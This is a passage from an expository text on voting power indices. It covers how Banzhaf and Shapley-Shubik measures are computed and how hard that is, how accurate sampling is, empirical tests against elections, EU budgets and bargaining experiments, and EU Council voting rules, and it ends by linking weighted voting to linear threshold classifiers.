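The exact method came from a mathematician named Cantor. Each player with weight w contributes a factor 1 + xʷ, in which the 1 stands for staying out of a coalition and the xʷ for joining. Multiplying the factors for B and C gives

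(1 + x²)(1 + x) = 1 + x + x² + x³.

The four terms stand for the empty coalition, C, B, and B with C, and each exponent is the coalition's number of votes. A's 3 votes turn a losing coalition into a winning one if it already has 1 to 3 votes. Three terms have exponents in that range, so A has three swings.

For B, the product is (1 + x³)(1 + x) = 1 + x + x³ + x⁴. B has a swing when the other members of its coalition have 2 or 3 votes in total. Only the x³ term qualifies, and its coefficient is 1, so B has one swing. In a larger game, several coalitions can have the same total, and the coefficient of each power of x is the number of coalitions with that total. Player i's number of swings is the sum of the coefficients in its product from the power q − wᵢ up to q − 1.

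The Shapley-Shubik index also depends on the size of each coalition, so Cantor used a second variable, y, to count members:

(1 + yx²)(1 + yx) = 1 + yx + yx² + y²x³.

A's three swings are now two coalitions of one player, worth 1/6 each, and one coalition of two players, worth 1/3. The total is 2/3, as before. Mathematicians call polynomials of this kind generating functions.

### Building a table of vote totals

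A computer can multiply the factors one at a time by keeping a table of how many coalitions have each number of votes. Programmers call this dynamic programming, because each step reuses the results of the one before. Staudacher, Kóczy and colleagues (2021), in *Computing Power Indices for Weighted Voting Games via Dynamic Programming*, set out the rule. When a player with weight w enters the table, a coalition with x votes either leaves that player out or consists of the player and an earlier coalition with x − w votes, so

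new T(x) = old T(x) + old T(x − w).

Only totals below the quota matter, because a swing is a losing coalition. For the committee, the table has four columns.

| Players entered so far | 0 votes | 1 vote | 2 votes | 3 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The 2 in the last row counts A alone and B with C, which both have 3 votes.

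Finding A's swings requires the table for B and C only. The obvious approach is to build a separate table for each player. Each table takes about nq additions, where n is the number of players and q is the quota, so all n tables take about n²q. Computer scientists write this as O(n²q), which means the running time grows at most in proportion to n²q.

Uno (2003), in *Efficient Computation of Power Indices for Weighted Majority Games*, reduced the time to compute all players' Banzhaf measures to O(nq). One can build the full table once and then remove a player by running the rule backwards. Removing A changes the last entry of the bottom row from 2 to 1. The row becomes 1, 1, 1, 1, and the entries for 1 to 3 votes add up to A's three swings. Removing B gives 1, 1, 0, 1, and the entries for 2 and 3 votes add up to B's one swing. The Shapley-Shubik index needs a separate count for each coalition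 size, which multiplies the work by n. Uno reduced the time for that index from O(n³q) to O(n²q).

For the Electoral College, with a quota of 270, nq is only 13,770. Matsui and Matsui report that a program of this type calculated the states' indices in a few minutes on an ordinary engineering workstation of the 1990s.

Staudacher and colleagues also describe Kurz's shortcut for games with a high quota. It counts winning coalitions down from the full coalition, so the table needs only one column for each winning total. In the weighted game for the eleven-member Security Council, the quota is 27 and the weights total 31, so the table needs five columns instead of the usual 27.

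### Large weights

An O(nq) algorithm can be slow even for a game that takes little space to write down, because the quota q can be enormous. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Here that length is the number of digits in the quota and the weights. If 50 shareholders have about a billion votes each, their weights take up only about 500 digits, but the table has tens of billions of columns. Adding one more digit to every weight makes the input about a tenth longer and the table ten times larger. An algorithm like this, which is fast only while the numbers are small, runs in "pseudo-polynomial" time.

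If the quota and all the weights share a common factor, dividing them by it reduces the number of columns. But real shareholdings seldom have a large common factor, and rounding them to create one can change which coalitions win.

Kakimura and Terai (2025), in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, reduced the dependence on the number of players. Their algorithm finds every player's Banzhaf measure in O(n + q log q) time. It first replaces the product of all the factors with a sum, by taking logarithms. As a series,

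log(1 + xʷ) = xʷ − x²ʷ/2 + x³ʷ/3 − …,

which has only about q/w terms below the quota. Players with the same weight have the same series, so even if every weight from 1 to q occurs, the total number of terms is about q × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/q), or roughly q log q. The algorithm then turns the sum back into a product with the help of the fast Fourier transform, a standard method for multiplying long polynomials.

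The remaining step is to remove each player without going through the whole table. Kakimura and Terai do this with running totals. The committee's bottom row, 1, 1, 1, 2, has the running totals 1, 2, 3, 5. The number of coalitions without B that have at most 3 votes is the running total at 3 minus the one at 3 − 2 = 1, which gives 5 − 2 = 3. Two coalitions without B have at most 1 vote, so B has 3 − 2 = 1 swing. Longer tables require alternately subtracting and adding running totals in steps of w, so each player takes about q/w operations.

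With 1,000 players and a quota of a million, nq is a billion and q log q is about 20 million. For the Shapley-Shubik index, the new algorithm takes O(nq log q) time, compared with O(n²q) for Uno's. These formulas omit constant factors and treat each addition as one step, even though the counts can be n binary digits long. The new algorithm is still pseudo-polynomial, so it helps when there are many players but helps little when there are billions of votes.

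If the weights are huge but the players are few, it is better to avoid the table. Aziz and Paterson cite an exact method by Klinz and Woeginger that takes O(n² × 2^(n/2)) time, whatever the size of the weights. It divides the players into two halves and lists the vote total of every coalition in each half. It then sorts the lists, which makes it quick to count the totals in one half that combine with a given total in the other to form a swing. With 50 players, each half has about 34 million coalitions, which a computer can handle easily.

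Repeated weights also make the indices easier to compute. Players with equal weights are interchangeable, so coalitions can be grouped by how many players of each weight they contain. For example, a permanent member's 57 swings in the Security Council fall into five cases, one for each number of non-permanent members from two to six. Aziz and Paterson show that with k different weights, the Banzhaf indices can be computed in O(k(n/k)ᵏ) time. For any fixed k this is polynomial, even if the weights have hundreds of digits.

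Games in which each weight is greater than all the smaller ones combined, such as [22; 18, 9, 4, 2, 1], are easier still. No two coalitions in such a game have the same number of votes, and an algorithm that considers the largest weights first finds the indices in time proportional to n. But Aziz and Paterson prove that the problem becomes as hard as it is for weighted voting games in general if each weight, listed from largest to smallest, need only exceed the sum of those after the next one.

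### Why counting swings is hard

The proof that the general problem is hard starts from subset sum, the problem of deciding whether any selection from a list of whole numbers adds up to exactly a given target. Anyone can check a proposed selection quickly by adding it up, but nobody knows a method of finding one that is fast for every list. Problems whose solutions are quick to check make up a class called NP. Subset sum is NP-complete, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

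Take the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 8 and the target 11. Make each number a player's weight, add a player with weight 1, and set the quota one above the target:

[12; 8, 6, 5, 3, 1].

The small player can change the result only by joining a coalition with exactly 11 votes. Two of the 16 coalitions of the other players have 11 votes, 8 + 3 and 6 + 5, so the small player has two swings. In every game built this way, the small player's number of swings equals the number of solutions to the subset-sum problem. An algorithm that quickly computed the Banzhaf measure in every weighted voting game could therefore count the solutions to every subset-sum problem just as quickly.

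Matsui and Matsui show that even deciding whether a player has any power is NP-complete. Luxembourg's case in 1958 was an easy subset-sum problem, because Luxembourg had power only if some of the other five members' weights added up to 11, and all five were even. Deciding whether the two largest players have equal power is also hard, so the difficulty is not confined to small players.

As far as anyone knows, counting solutions is harder than finding one. The class of counting problems that corresponds to NP is called #P, pronounced "sharp P". In *NP-completeness of some problems concerning voting games* (1990), Prasad and Kelly proved in effect that counting a player's swings is among the hardest problems in this class. Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou proved a similar result for the Shapley-Shubik index in 1994.

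The Shapley-Shubik case takes an extra step, because swings of different sizes have different weights. Deng and Papadimitriou used subset-sum problems in which every solution has the same number of elements. Both solutions in the example have two elements, so the small player is the pivot in 2! × 2! = 4 orders for each solution. That makes 8 of the 120 orders, and dividing 8 by 4 gives the number of solutions.

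Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra (2008), in *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison*, show that some such conversion is unavoidable. Without it, the number of orders in which a player is pivotal would have to equal the answer to the counting problem, which can be any whole number. But a player is never pivotal in exactly 7 orders, because at most three players can be arranged in at most six orders, and with four or more players the number of pivotal orders is always even.

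Their main result is that comparing a player's power in two games is complete for a class called PP, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in that class. In one of their examples, an airline choosing between two alliances may only want to know which would give it more power. The comparison is this hard even though it seems to require less than computing the two exact figures. PP contains the problems of deciding whether more than half of a set of candidates pass some quick test.

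A simple argument shows that comparisons of the Banzhaf measure belong to this class. Suppose both games have n players and the airline has s₁ swings in the first and s₂ in the second. Pooling the coalitions of the other players from both games gives 2ⁿ candidates. A coalition from the first game passes if it is a swing, and a coalition from the second passes if it is not. The number that pass is s₁ + 2ⁿ⁻¹ − s₂, which is more than half of the pool exactly when s₁ > s₂. In the committee, A has three swings with a quota of 4 and two with a quota of 5, so 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 of the 8 candidates pass.

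Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra showed that deciding whether a merger would raise two players' combined Shapley-Shubik index is also in PP. They conjectured that the problem is as hard as any in that class, and other researchers later confirmed this.

Kaczmarek and Rothe (2024) study what happens when someone can choose which players join a weighted voting game. For example, Poland might insist that Germany's power not rise when Ukraine enters the EU. Given a game, a list of possible new players and a limit on how many may join, the problem is to decide whether some selection would raise a particular player's power. For both indices, this problem is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems in which one has to search for a selection and then solve a PP problem to check it. The same holds for lowering the player's power or keeping it the same. Researchers had previously known only that these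 problems were at least as hard as PP and no harder than NP^PP.

These results don't make real institutions hard to analyse, because they describe how the time grows in the worst case, and the worst cases have very long numbers. In Kaczmarek and Rothe's proof, the weights are built from powers of ten whose exponents grow with the size of a logical formula. If ten countries wanted to join the EU, a computer could calculate the indices for all 1,024 possible selections of those countries. Large companies are a more realistic difficulty. In *Computing Power Indices for Large Voting Games*, Leech names computation as one reason researchers have made limited use of power indices in practice.

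### How accurate sampling is

Random sampling avoids both long tables and long lists of coalitions. To estimate a player's Shapley-Shubik index, shuffle the players many times and record how often the player is the pivot. For the Banzhaf measure, toss a coin for each of the other players and record how often the resulting coalition is a swing. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the error. With m independent samples, the probability that the estimate is wrong by ε or more is at most

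2 × e^(−2mε²).

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, this probability must be no more than 0.05. Solving for m gives ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 random orders. Halving the error takes four times as many orders.

The formula does not include the number of players or the size of their weights, so 18,400 orders are enough for one player in a committee of three or a company with a million shareholders. Making all the estimates accurate at once takes more orders, but not many more. The same orders can be used for every player, and about 38,100 would give the same guarantee for all 51 members of the Electoral College together.

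Matsui and Matsui correct the estimates using the fact that a player with more votes never has less power. If a state with 4 electoral votes gets a higher estimate than a state with 5, the best estimate for both under that restriction is the average of the two estimates.

Sampling also works for games without weights, since it requires only a way to test whether a coalition wins. Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues (2008), in *Approximating Power Indices*, analyse methods of this kind and prove that for coalitional games in general, no approximation algorithm, randomised or not, can do much better. These limits do not rule out better methods for particular kinds of game, such as the table of vote totals for weighted games with a moderate quota. In the journal version, printed in 2010, Bachrach and colleagues stress that the indices apply to any simple game.

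Kakimura and Terai cite a proof that even approximating the Shapley-Shubik index within a constant factor is intractable unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm. Sampling is still easy because its guarantee measures error differently. Hoeffding's bound limits the absolute error, the difference between the estimate and the true figure. An approximation within a constant factor limits the relative error, so it must give exactly zero for a null player and more than zero for everyone else. It would therefore solve the NP-complete problem of telling null players from the others.

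Suppose a subset-sum problem with 60 numbers has exactly one solution. The small player in the corresponding game has a Banzhaf measure of 1/2⁶⁰. A random sample of coalitions will almost certainly contain no swings for that player, so the estimate will be zero. That is well within 0.01 of the true value, but it doesn't help decide whether the player is null.

The difference also matters in ordinary cases. A non-permanent member of the eleven-member Security Council has a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/462, or 0.22 per cent. The guarantee allows an error of 0.01, or one percentage point, so the estimate could be more than five times the true figure. In practice it would be much closer, since the member would be the pivot in about 40 of the 18,400 orders, give or take six or so. But reducing the error to a tenth of the true figure, with 95 per cent confidence, would take roughly 177,000 orders.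 Sampling is therefore a poor way to compare the weak members of a large body, though it measures the powerful ones well.

### Finding weights for a chosen distribution of power

Nassau County's board knew how much power each town should have and needed to find voting weights that would produce it. This inverse problem often has no exact solution, because the number of different games is finite even though the weights can vary continuously.

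Suppose three members should have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the power on the normalised Banzhaf index. The natural first attempt is to give them 50, 30 and 20 votes, with a quota of 51. This is the same game as [4; 3, 2, 1], so their power is 60, 20 and 20 per cent. The first member has too much power and the second too little. If one vote moves from the first to the second, making the votes 49, 31 and 20, any two members can pass a motion and each has a third of the power. No weights give a result between these two. A computer can improve on a first attempt by repeatedly adjusting the votes and recalculating the indices, but in a small body the indices will jump in this way.

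In large bodies one can often set the weights equal to the desired powers, as the square-root schemes for the EU Council do. Leech (2010), in *Power Indices in Large Voting Bodies*, notes that the square-root rule is hard to apply in general because it prescribes powers rather than weights, but becomes easy when power is nearly proportional to weight. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* describes earlier research in which a quota near half the total weight made power match weight with high probability, under assumptions about how the weights arise that may not hold for a given body. Kurz (2018), in *Approximating Power by Weights*, instead derives precise limits on the error of approximating power by weight for several indices, and shows that for some purposes no such approximation is possible.

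Leech argues that power approaches weight as the votes become more widely dispersed. Having many voters does not guarantee this dispersion. One can measure it by dividing 1 by the sum of the squares of the members' shares. For equal voters, this gives the number of voters. If one shareholder has a third of the votes and a very large number of small ones have the rest, it gives only about 9.

Two companies listed in London illustrate the difference. Leech had to make assumptions about the smaller holdings, which the data did not include.

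| Company | Largest shareholder's votes | Shapley-Shubik index | Normalised Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 2.9% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Conder Group | 35.3% | 50.5% | 92.2% |

Conder's second-largest shareholder had 12.5 per cent of the votes but only 0.3 per cent of the power on the normalised Banzhaf index.

The inverse problem has a simple answer for the Shapley-Shubik index when there is one large shareholder and a great many tiny ones. The large shareholder has a share w of the votes, too small to pass or block a motion alone. In a random order, it is equally likely to arrive at any point while the other votes, 1 − w in total, are coming in. It is the pivot if the votes already in are short of the quota by no more than w. Its index is therefore w/(1 − w), a formula that Leech takes from work by Shapley and a co-author. A shareholder with 20 per cent of the votes has 25 per cent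 of the power, and one with 40 per cent has 67 per cent. A shareholder who should have half the power needs a third of the votes.

The Banzhaf measure can differ greatly from the Shapley-Shubik index. Suppose 10,000 shareholders have one vote each and a motion needs a simple majority. Another shareholder would need 5,000 votes for a Shapley-Shubik index of one half, but only about 67 for a Banzhaf measure of one half. The Banzhaf measure assumes that each shareholder votes yes or no with equal probability, and the gap between the 10,000 shareholders' yes and no votes is then at most 67 about half the time.

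## Tests against real votes and bargaining experiments

The American political scientist William Riker made one of the earliest attempts to test a power index on real politicians. In 1953 and 1954, dozens of deputies in the French National Assembly changed parties, and in a 1959 article Riker asked whether they had moved to gain power. The parties were fairly disciplined, so he treated each one as a single player whose weight was its number of deputies. He then divided each party's Shapley-Shubik index equally among its members and compared the deputies' shares before and after each move. He found no good evidence that they were seeking power.

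In *Voting Power and Parliamentary Defections*, Felsenthal and Machover (2000) repeated the test with the Banzhaf measure. They calculated a deputy's power in two steps, first within the party and then in the Assembly, as Penrose had done for citizens. The first deputy to move went from a party of 56 to one of 46, and his power fell from 0.0207 to 0.0197. Of the 39 moves they list, some by groups of deputies, 29 reduced the movers' power. In 16 of these, a deputy left a party to sit alone and lost between 69 and 92 per cent of his power.

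These losses follow from the square-root effect, which favours members of large parties in an assembly with many parties. When there are few parties, a deputy can gain power by moving to a smaller one. For example, [51; 50, 49, 1] is the same game as [4; 3, 2, 1]. If a deputy leaves the largest party and joins the smallest, the game becomes [51; 49, 49, 2] and the deputy's power triples from 0.084 to 0.25.

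The French result is weak evidence against the indices because it tests two claims at once, that an index measures power and that deputies want the power it measures. Felsenthal and Machover never thought the second claim likely. No deputy could have worked out these figures by intuition, and a deputy who wanted influence would have cared about how the parties actually voted.

### Are large elections closer?

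A more direct test concerns the assumption that people vote like independent coin tosses. If they do, the typical gap between two parties, as a percentage of the vote, is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. Four times as many voters should halve it. This is why a single voter's chance of deciding an election falls only as 1/√n in Penrose's and Banzhaf's calculations.

Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi tested the Banzhaf index's coin-tossing model of voting in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004). They took the presidential vote in every US state from 1960 to 2000, excluding the District of Columbia, and fitted a curve in which the percentage margin is proportional to the number of voters raised to an exponent. The exponent would be −0.5 if voters tossed coins, and 0 if large elections were no closer than small ones. The best fit was −0.16, so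 four times as many voters reduced the typical margin by about 20 per cent, rather than the 50 per cent predicted by coin tossing.

They then repeated the analysis for five other sets of elections:

- lower houses of US state legislatures, 1984–90
- US state senates, 1984–90
- the US House of Representatives, 1896–1992
- the US Senate, 1988–96
- national elections in Europe, 1950–98

The analysis excluded races in which the loser had less than 10 per cent of the vote. In every set, the best-fitting exponent was closer to 0 than to −0.5. An exponent of about −0.1 fits the results overall, so the chance of a decisive vote falls roughly as 1/n⁰·⁹, close to 1/n.

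The difference is large. A voter's chance of being decisive is approximately the probability density of the vote share at 50 per cent, divided by the number of voters, n. Suppose forecasters expect one party to get 52 per cent of the vote, with a standard error of 3 percentage points, whatever the size of the electorate.

| Voters | Chance of a decisive vote, coin tossing | Chance of a decisive vote, forecast |
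|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0008 | 0.00001 |

With a hundred times as many voters, the chance that one vote is decisive falls by a factor of 10 under coin tossing but by a factor of 100 under the forecast.

This undermines Banzhaf's conclusion that the Electoral College favours large states. In his 1960 figures, a New Yorker had 1.8 times an Alaskan's power. If the chance of deciding a state's result falls as 1/n, the Alaskan instead has nearly five times the New Yorker's power. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi also report estimates from a forecasting model for presidential elections from 1952 to 1992, except 1968. In these estimates, a voter's chance of deciding the presidency varied little with state size, though it was slightly higher in the very smallest states.

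They conclude that giving each district or country votes in proportion to its population is basically fair, and that square-root weights are unfair to people in the larger ones. Their results strictly imply weights proportional to population raised to the power 0.9, but they hesitate to recommend those weights because the proportional rule is close and easier to explain.

### Opinions that move together

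The coin-tossing model fails because voters respond to the same events. A recession or a scandal can move millions of votes in one direction, and these shifts do not cancel out in a larger electorate. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in the 2000 presidential election, but its vote share was hardly easier to predict. If California had behaved like 38 independent Vermonts, its vote share would have varied only about a sixth as much as Vermont's.

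Gelman, Katz and Bafumi confirmed this explanation with a simulation. They removed the national swing from the presidential vote in each congressional district, then shuffled the 435 districts at random among the states, which broke the links between neighbouring districts. In the shuffled data the best-fitting power was −0.494, almost exactly what coin tossing predicts. The square-root rule would therefore work if there were no state, regional or national swings.

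In *On Penrose's Square-root Law and Beyond*, Kirsch (2007) worked out which weights are fair when voters influence one another or share a common influence. He calls a council's weights fair if the difference between yes and no votes in the council is, on average, as close as possible to the difference in a popular vote. Each country's weight should then equal the average number of its voters who agree with its representative minus the average number who disagree.

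In one of Kirsch's models, each proposal has a "collective bias", Z, between −1 and 1, and each voter says yes with probability (1 + Z)/2. A bias of 0.1 produces about 55 per cent yes votes. If the bias averages 0.1 in size, with either sign equally likely, the expected margin between the two sides in a country of a million voters is about 100,000, compared with about 800 if each voter tossed a fair coin independently. As long as the average size of the bias does not depend on population, the margin grows in proportion to population, and the country's voting weight should too.

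Straffin's homogeneity assumption, which leads to the Shapley-Shubik index, is a special case in which all values of Z are equally likely. The same approach can reproduce the election results. If the average bias shrinks with population n as 1/n⁰·¹, fair weights are proportional to n⁰·⁹.

Kirsch's other model has no common bias, but each voter tends to agree with the average of the others. Physicists use the same equations for magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to line up. The strength of the tendency is a number β. Below β = 1, the expected majority is

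√(2n / (π(1 − β))),

so the square-root rule still holds. Above 1, it is C × n, where C is the positive solution of C = tanh(βC) and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. With a million voters, the expected majority is about 1,600 at β = 0.75 but about 170,000 at β = 1.01. A moderate amount of imitation is therefore harmless to the square-root rule, but a little more overturns it.

Both models assume that voters in different countries are independent. This is convenient for the proof but doubtful for Europe, where a financial crisis or a war can affect opinion in many countries at once.

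### Power and the EU budget

Election margins test the Banzhaf measure as a measure of influence. The Shapley-Shubik index, understood as a share of a prize, needs a different test. The EU budget is a natural choice because most of it is farm subsidies and regional aid that governments bargain over. In *What determines EU decision making*, Kauppi and Widgrén (2004) compared need and power in the Council as explanations of the members' budget shares from 1976 to 2001. They attributed at least 60 per cent of spending to power, and as much as 90 per cent when they allowed for governments with similar preferences voting together.

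Widgrén (2006), in *Budget Allocation in an Expanding EU*, reports a simpler test with 46 observations, one for each country in each period between enlargements. If budget shares match the Shapley-Shubik index, each extra percentage point of power should bring one extra point of the budget. The estimate was 1.12 points, or almost exactly 1 after adjusting for cooperation between France and Germany. The Council seldom holds formal votes on spending, but Widgrén argues that governments still bargain with the voting rules in mind.

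Later work found a smaller effect. *Key drivers of EU budget allocation* (Zaporozhets, García-Valiñas and Kurz, 2015) extended the data to 2012, with 575 observations, and used statistical methods designed for shares. With each country's farm output and relative income held constant, an extra point on the Shapley-Shubik index brought between 0.35 and 0.43 points of the budget, compared with between 0.55 and 0.65 in the original estimates.

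They also tried the nucleolus, which divides a prize so that the largest complaint of any coalition is as small as possible. In [4; 3, 2, 1] it gives everything to A, because A can always threaten to replace B with C, or C with B. An extra point on the nucleolus brought only 0.13 to 0.16 points of the budget. The two measures fitted the data about equally well once the regressions allowed for changes in the EU's size, even though the nucleolus gave Belgium and the Netherlands no power from 1973 to 1985.

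The evidence supports a link between voting strength and money, but it does little to show which measure is right. All the measures give more power to large countries, which would receive more money under almost any rule. The regressions by Zaporozhets and colleagues include no separate variable for population, so the indices may partly stand in for it. In those regressions, the indices did explain budget shares better than raw voting weights did.

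The 2004 enlargement was a harder test, because the prediction concerned new members. Widgrén's model put the annual cost to the fifteen older members at 20.1 billion euros, and the 2005 figures differed from this by more than 15 billion. Widgrén replies that the index makes long-run predictions and that the older members had fixed the main spending limits before the newcomers arrived. Kauppi and Widgrén later argued in *The Excess Power Puzzle of the EU Budget* that such one-off bargains have lasting effects, mainly to the benefit of France and Spain. This is plausible, but if old bargains can outweigh current votes for years, budget shares in any given year are weak evidence for or against the index.

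### The price of a vote

*Legislative Bargaining under Weighted Voting* (Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere, 2005) presents a rival theory, which predicts that each member's expected share of a prize is usually proportional to its voting weight. In its model, one member proposes a division and the others vote on it. The proposer wants to win a majority while giving away as little as possible. If two members with one vote each can replace a member with two votes, the larger member cannot demand more than the two small ones together. Competition therefore tends to equalize what members can demand per vote. The paper allows an exception when many members have large weights, because small members may then gain disproportionately from their chances to make proposals.

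In the Council of 1958, Belgium and the Netherlands together could replace Germany in a winning coalition. Dividing the prize in proportion to voting weight would give Germany a quarter and the other two an eighth each, while the Shapley-Shubik index gives Germany 23.3 per cent and the other two 15 per cent each. Luxembourg's official vote could never change the result, so the proportional division has to give it a weight of zero. Ansolabehere, Snyder and colleagues (2003) studied how European parties divided cabinet posts between 1946 and 2001. They first worked out weights from the coalitions that could form, because seat counts can be a misleading measure of a party's bargaining position.

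Montero's *Proportional Payoffs in Legislative Bargaining with Weighted Voting* shows that equal prices hold in large games with many similar members, but not necessarily in the smaller games found in practice, where prices can be substantially unequal. In the committee [4; 3, 2, 1], for example, B and C cannot reach the quota without A, so competition does not limit A's price.

### Dividing 120 points

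Laboratory experiments avoid many of the problems with budget data, because the researchers control the rules and know how much there is to divide. For *Enlargement and the Balance of Power*, Montero, Sefton and Zhang (2005) recruited 160 students at the University of Nottingham to play three weighted voting games. In each round, a group had 120 points to divide. Anyone could propose a division, and the first proposal with enough votes took effect. If the group ran out of time, everyone got nothing, but this never happened. The students played ten rounds with changing partners and roles, and earned about £12 on average.

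The first game, [5; 3, 2, 2], has the same winning coalitions as [4; 3, 2, 1]. The second lowers the quota to 4, so any two players can win. The third keeps the quota at 5 but adds a player with one vote.

| Game and player | Shapley-Shubik prediction | Banzhaf prediction (normalised) | Nucleolus prediction | Average points, all rounds | Average points, last four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
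| [5; 3, 2, 2], strong player | 80 | 72 | 120 | 80.6 | 91.1 |
| [5; 3, 2, 2], each weak player | 20 | 24 | 0 | 19.7 | 14.4 |
| [4; 3, 2, 2], strong player | 40 | 40 | 40 | 46.2 | 47.2 |
| [4; 3, 2, 2], each weak player | 40 | 40 | 40 | 36.9 | 36.4 |
| [5; 3, 2, 2, 1], strong player | 50 | 50 | 40 | 59.7 | 68.9 |
| [5; 3, 2, 2, 1], each weak player | 30 | 30 | 40 | 27.3 | 25.1 |
| [5; 3, 2, 2, 1], new player | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5.6 | 0.9 |

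The strong player's average of 80.6 in the first game, which appears to support the Shapley-Shubik index, combines early rounds with later ones in which the students bargained differently. In the first round, 17 of the 48 groups across the three games divided the points equally among everyone. By the last round only two did, and 41 groups formed coalitions with no unnecessary members. In the first game, the strong player learned to play the weak ones off against each other, and its earnings rose well above 80, towards the nucleolus. In the third game, earnings moved away from the nucleolus.

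The indices predicted how players' points would change better than they predicted the amounts. Adding a player to the first game should help the weak players, because the strong player loses its veto, and their average rose from 19.7 to 27.3 points. Adding a player and raising the quota in the second game should help the strong player, whose average rose from 46.2 to 59.7. Both increases were statistically significant. The nucleolus correctly predicted the first change but predicted no gain for the strong player in the second game.

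The players' labels also influenced the experiment's results, and no index includes this effect. In the second game, 101 of the 160 rounds ended with two players taking 60 points each. The player labelled 2 was in such a coalition more than twice as often as the player labelled 3, although they had equal votes.

These results concern bargaining over a prize, so they do not count against the Banzhaf measure as a measure of influence. By contrast, *The Performance of Classical Power Indices* found, in a large sample of British companies, that the Banzhaf index behaved as expected when share ownership patterns varied, while the Shapley-Shubik index did not. But this test compares the indices with what seems reasonable for shareholders of different sizes, which is weaker evidence than a record of the decisions those shareholders influenced.

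### Whether a measure should ignore preferences

Defenders of the indices reply to most of these tests that a constitution should not depend on how people happen to vote today. Voters and governments change, but voting rules may last for decades. Leech argues from rights that every voter is free to vote either way, so every combination of votes should count once, however unlikely it is.

The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis objected in 1999 to using the indices for the EU. They argued that power there depends on what governments want, and on procedures that let the European Commission and Parliament shape a proposal before the Council votes. For example, if A in [4; 3, 2, 1] wants to spend the least, C the most and B something in between, a proposal that both A and C support will usually suit B as well. C can change the result only when A votes yes and B votes no,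 so C will have almost no influence, despite a Banzhaf measure of 1/4.

This is a good objection to using an index to predict next year's decisions. It is less convincing against using one to design a constitution, because C may later be the member in the middle, and B would then have almost no influence. Koenig and Braeuninger (1997) similarly distinguish studying the choice of rules from studying choices made within them, though they think neither approach fully captures the EU's institutions.

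Gelman, Katz and Bafumi accept that a constitution should ignore passing preferences. Nobody proposes giving Utah and Massachusetts extra electoral votes on the grounds that their voters are far from the national centre. But treating all voters equally does not require assuming that all combinations of votes are equally likely. Kirsch's collective-bias model favours neither side and treats all voters in a country alike, yet it leads to weights proportional to population.

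The statement that B has one swing in [4; 3, 2, 1] follows from the rules, so no election can refute it. Elections can't refute the axioms either, because these are requirements for a measure rather than claims about how people behave. Data can refute the claim that square-root weights give citizens equal chances of affecting a decision, and the election results are strong evidence against it. Data can also refute predictions about how a prize will be divided. The experiments refute the exact shares predicted but support some of the predicted changes.

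Kirsch still prefers the square-root rule for constitutions. He argues that patterns of agreement change within a few years, that churches, parties and unions are losing influence over voters, and that small countries need protection from large ones. The last argument is the strongest, but it supports favouring citizens of small countries rather than giving everyone equal influence.

### The EU Council since Nice

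The choice of rule matters most in the EU Council, whose members range in size from Malta to Germany. The Treaty of Nice, agreed in 2000, gave Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom 29 votes each, and Spain and Poland 27 each. With 27 members, a decision needed 255 of the 345 votes and a majority of states. The following shares come from the populations and weights that Widgrén lists.

| Country | Share of EU population, 2005 | Share of Nice votes | Share of square-root weights |
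|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 16.8% | 8.4% | 9.5% |
| France | 12.7% | 8.4% | 8.3% |
| Poland | 7.8% | 7.8% | 6.4% |
| Netherlands | 3.3% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| Luxembourg | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

Germany had more than twice Poland's population but only two more votes. The Treaty of Lisbon, signed in 2007, replaced these weights with a double majority of states and population, which took effect on 1 November 2014. Poland stood to lose its advantage, which helps explain why it pressed for the Jagiellonian Compromise. The compromise would have given Germany about one and a half times Poland's weight, compared with more than twice in Lisbon's population test.

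The voting rules may also have affected how much enlargement cost the older members. Widgrén estimated that the 2004 enlargement would cost them 20.1 billion euros a year under the Nice rules, 19.8 billion under square-root weights and 17.7 billion under the double-majority rule, which was proposed in the failed Constitutional Treaty and later adopted in the Lisbon Treaty. The model's large error for 2005 makes the amounts unreliable. The ranking is more believable, since rules that favour large countries should leave less money for the new members, most of which were small.

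The double majority rule, which requires 55 per cent of the states representing 65 per cent of the population, is still in force in 2026. The population test favours large countries, while the count of states gives Luxembourg the same weight as Germany.

Whether this is fair to citizens depends largely on how much closer large elections are than small ones. On the 2005 populations, Germany should have about 13 times Luxembourg's power if voters are independent, and about 180 times if large elections are no closer than small ones. The 0.9th-power rule gives about 108. The election data fit the higher figures better, but they come from contests between parties, and citizens don't vote directly on the questions ministers decide in the Council.

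## From voters to features, 1980–2017

A bank can decide on loans by the same rule that a committee uses to pass motions. Suppose it gives applicants 3 points for a steady job (A), 2 for owning a home (B) and 1 for having savings (C), and lends to anyone with at least 4 points. The quota and weights are the same as the committee's, [4; 3, 2, 1]. Applicants get the loan if they have a job and either a home or savings, just as the committee passes a motion if A and either B or C support it.

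In machine learning, the facts about an applicant are called features, and a rule that turns them into a decision is called a classifier. The bank's classifier is a linear threshold function, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) treats majority voting as a special case and gives "weighted-majority" as another name for linear threshold functions. An applicant with a job and savings but no home corresponds to the coalition AC. A has three swings, so having a job changes the decision for three of the four combinations of home and savings.

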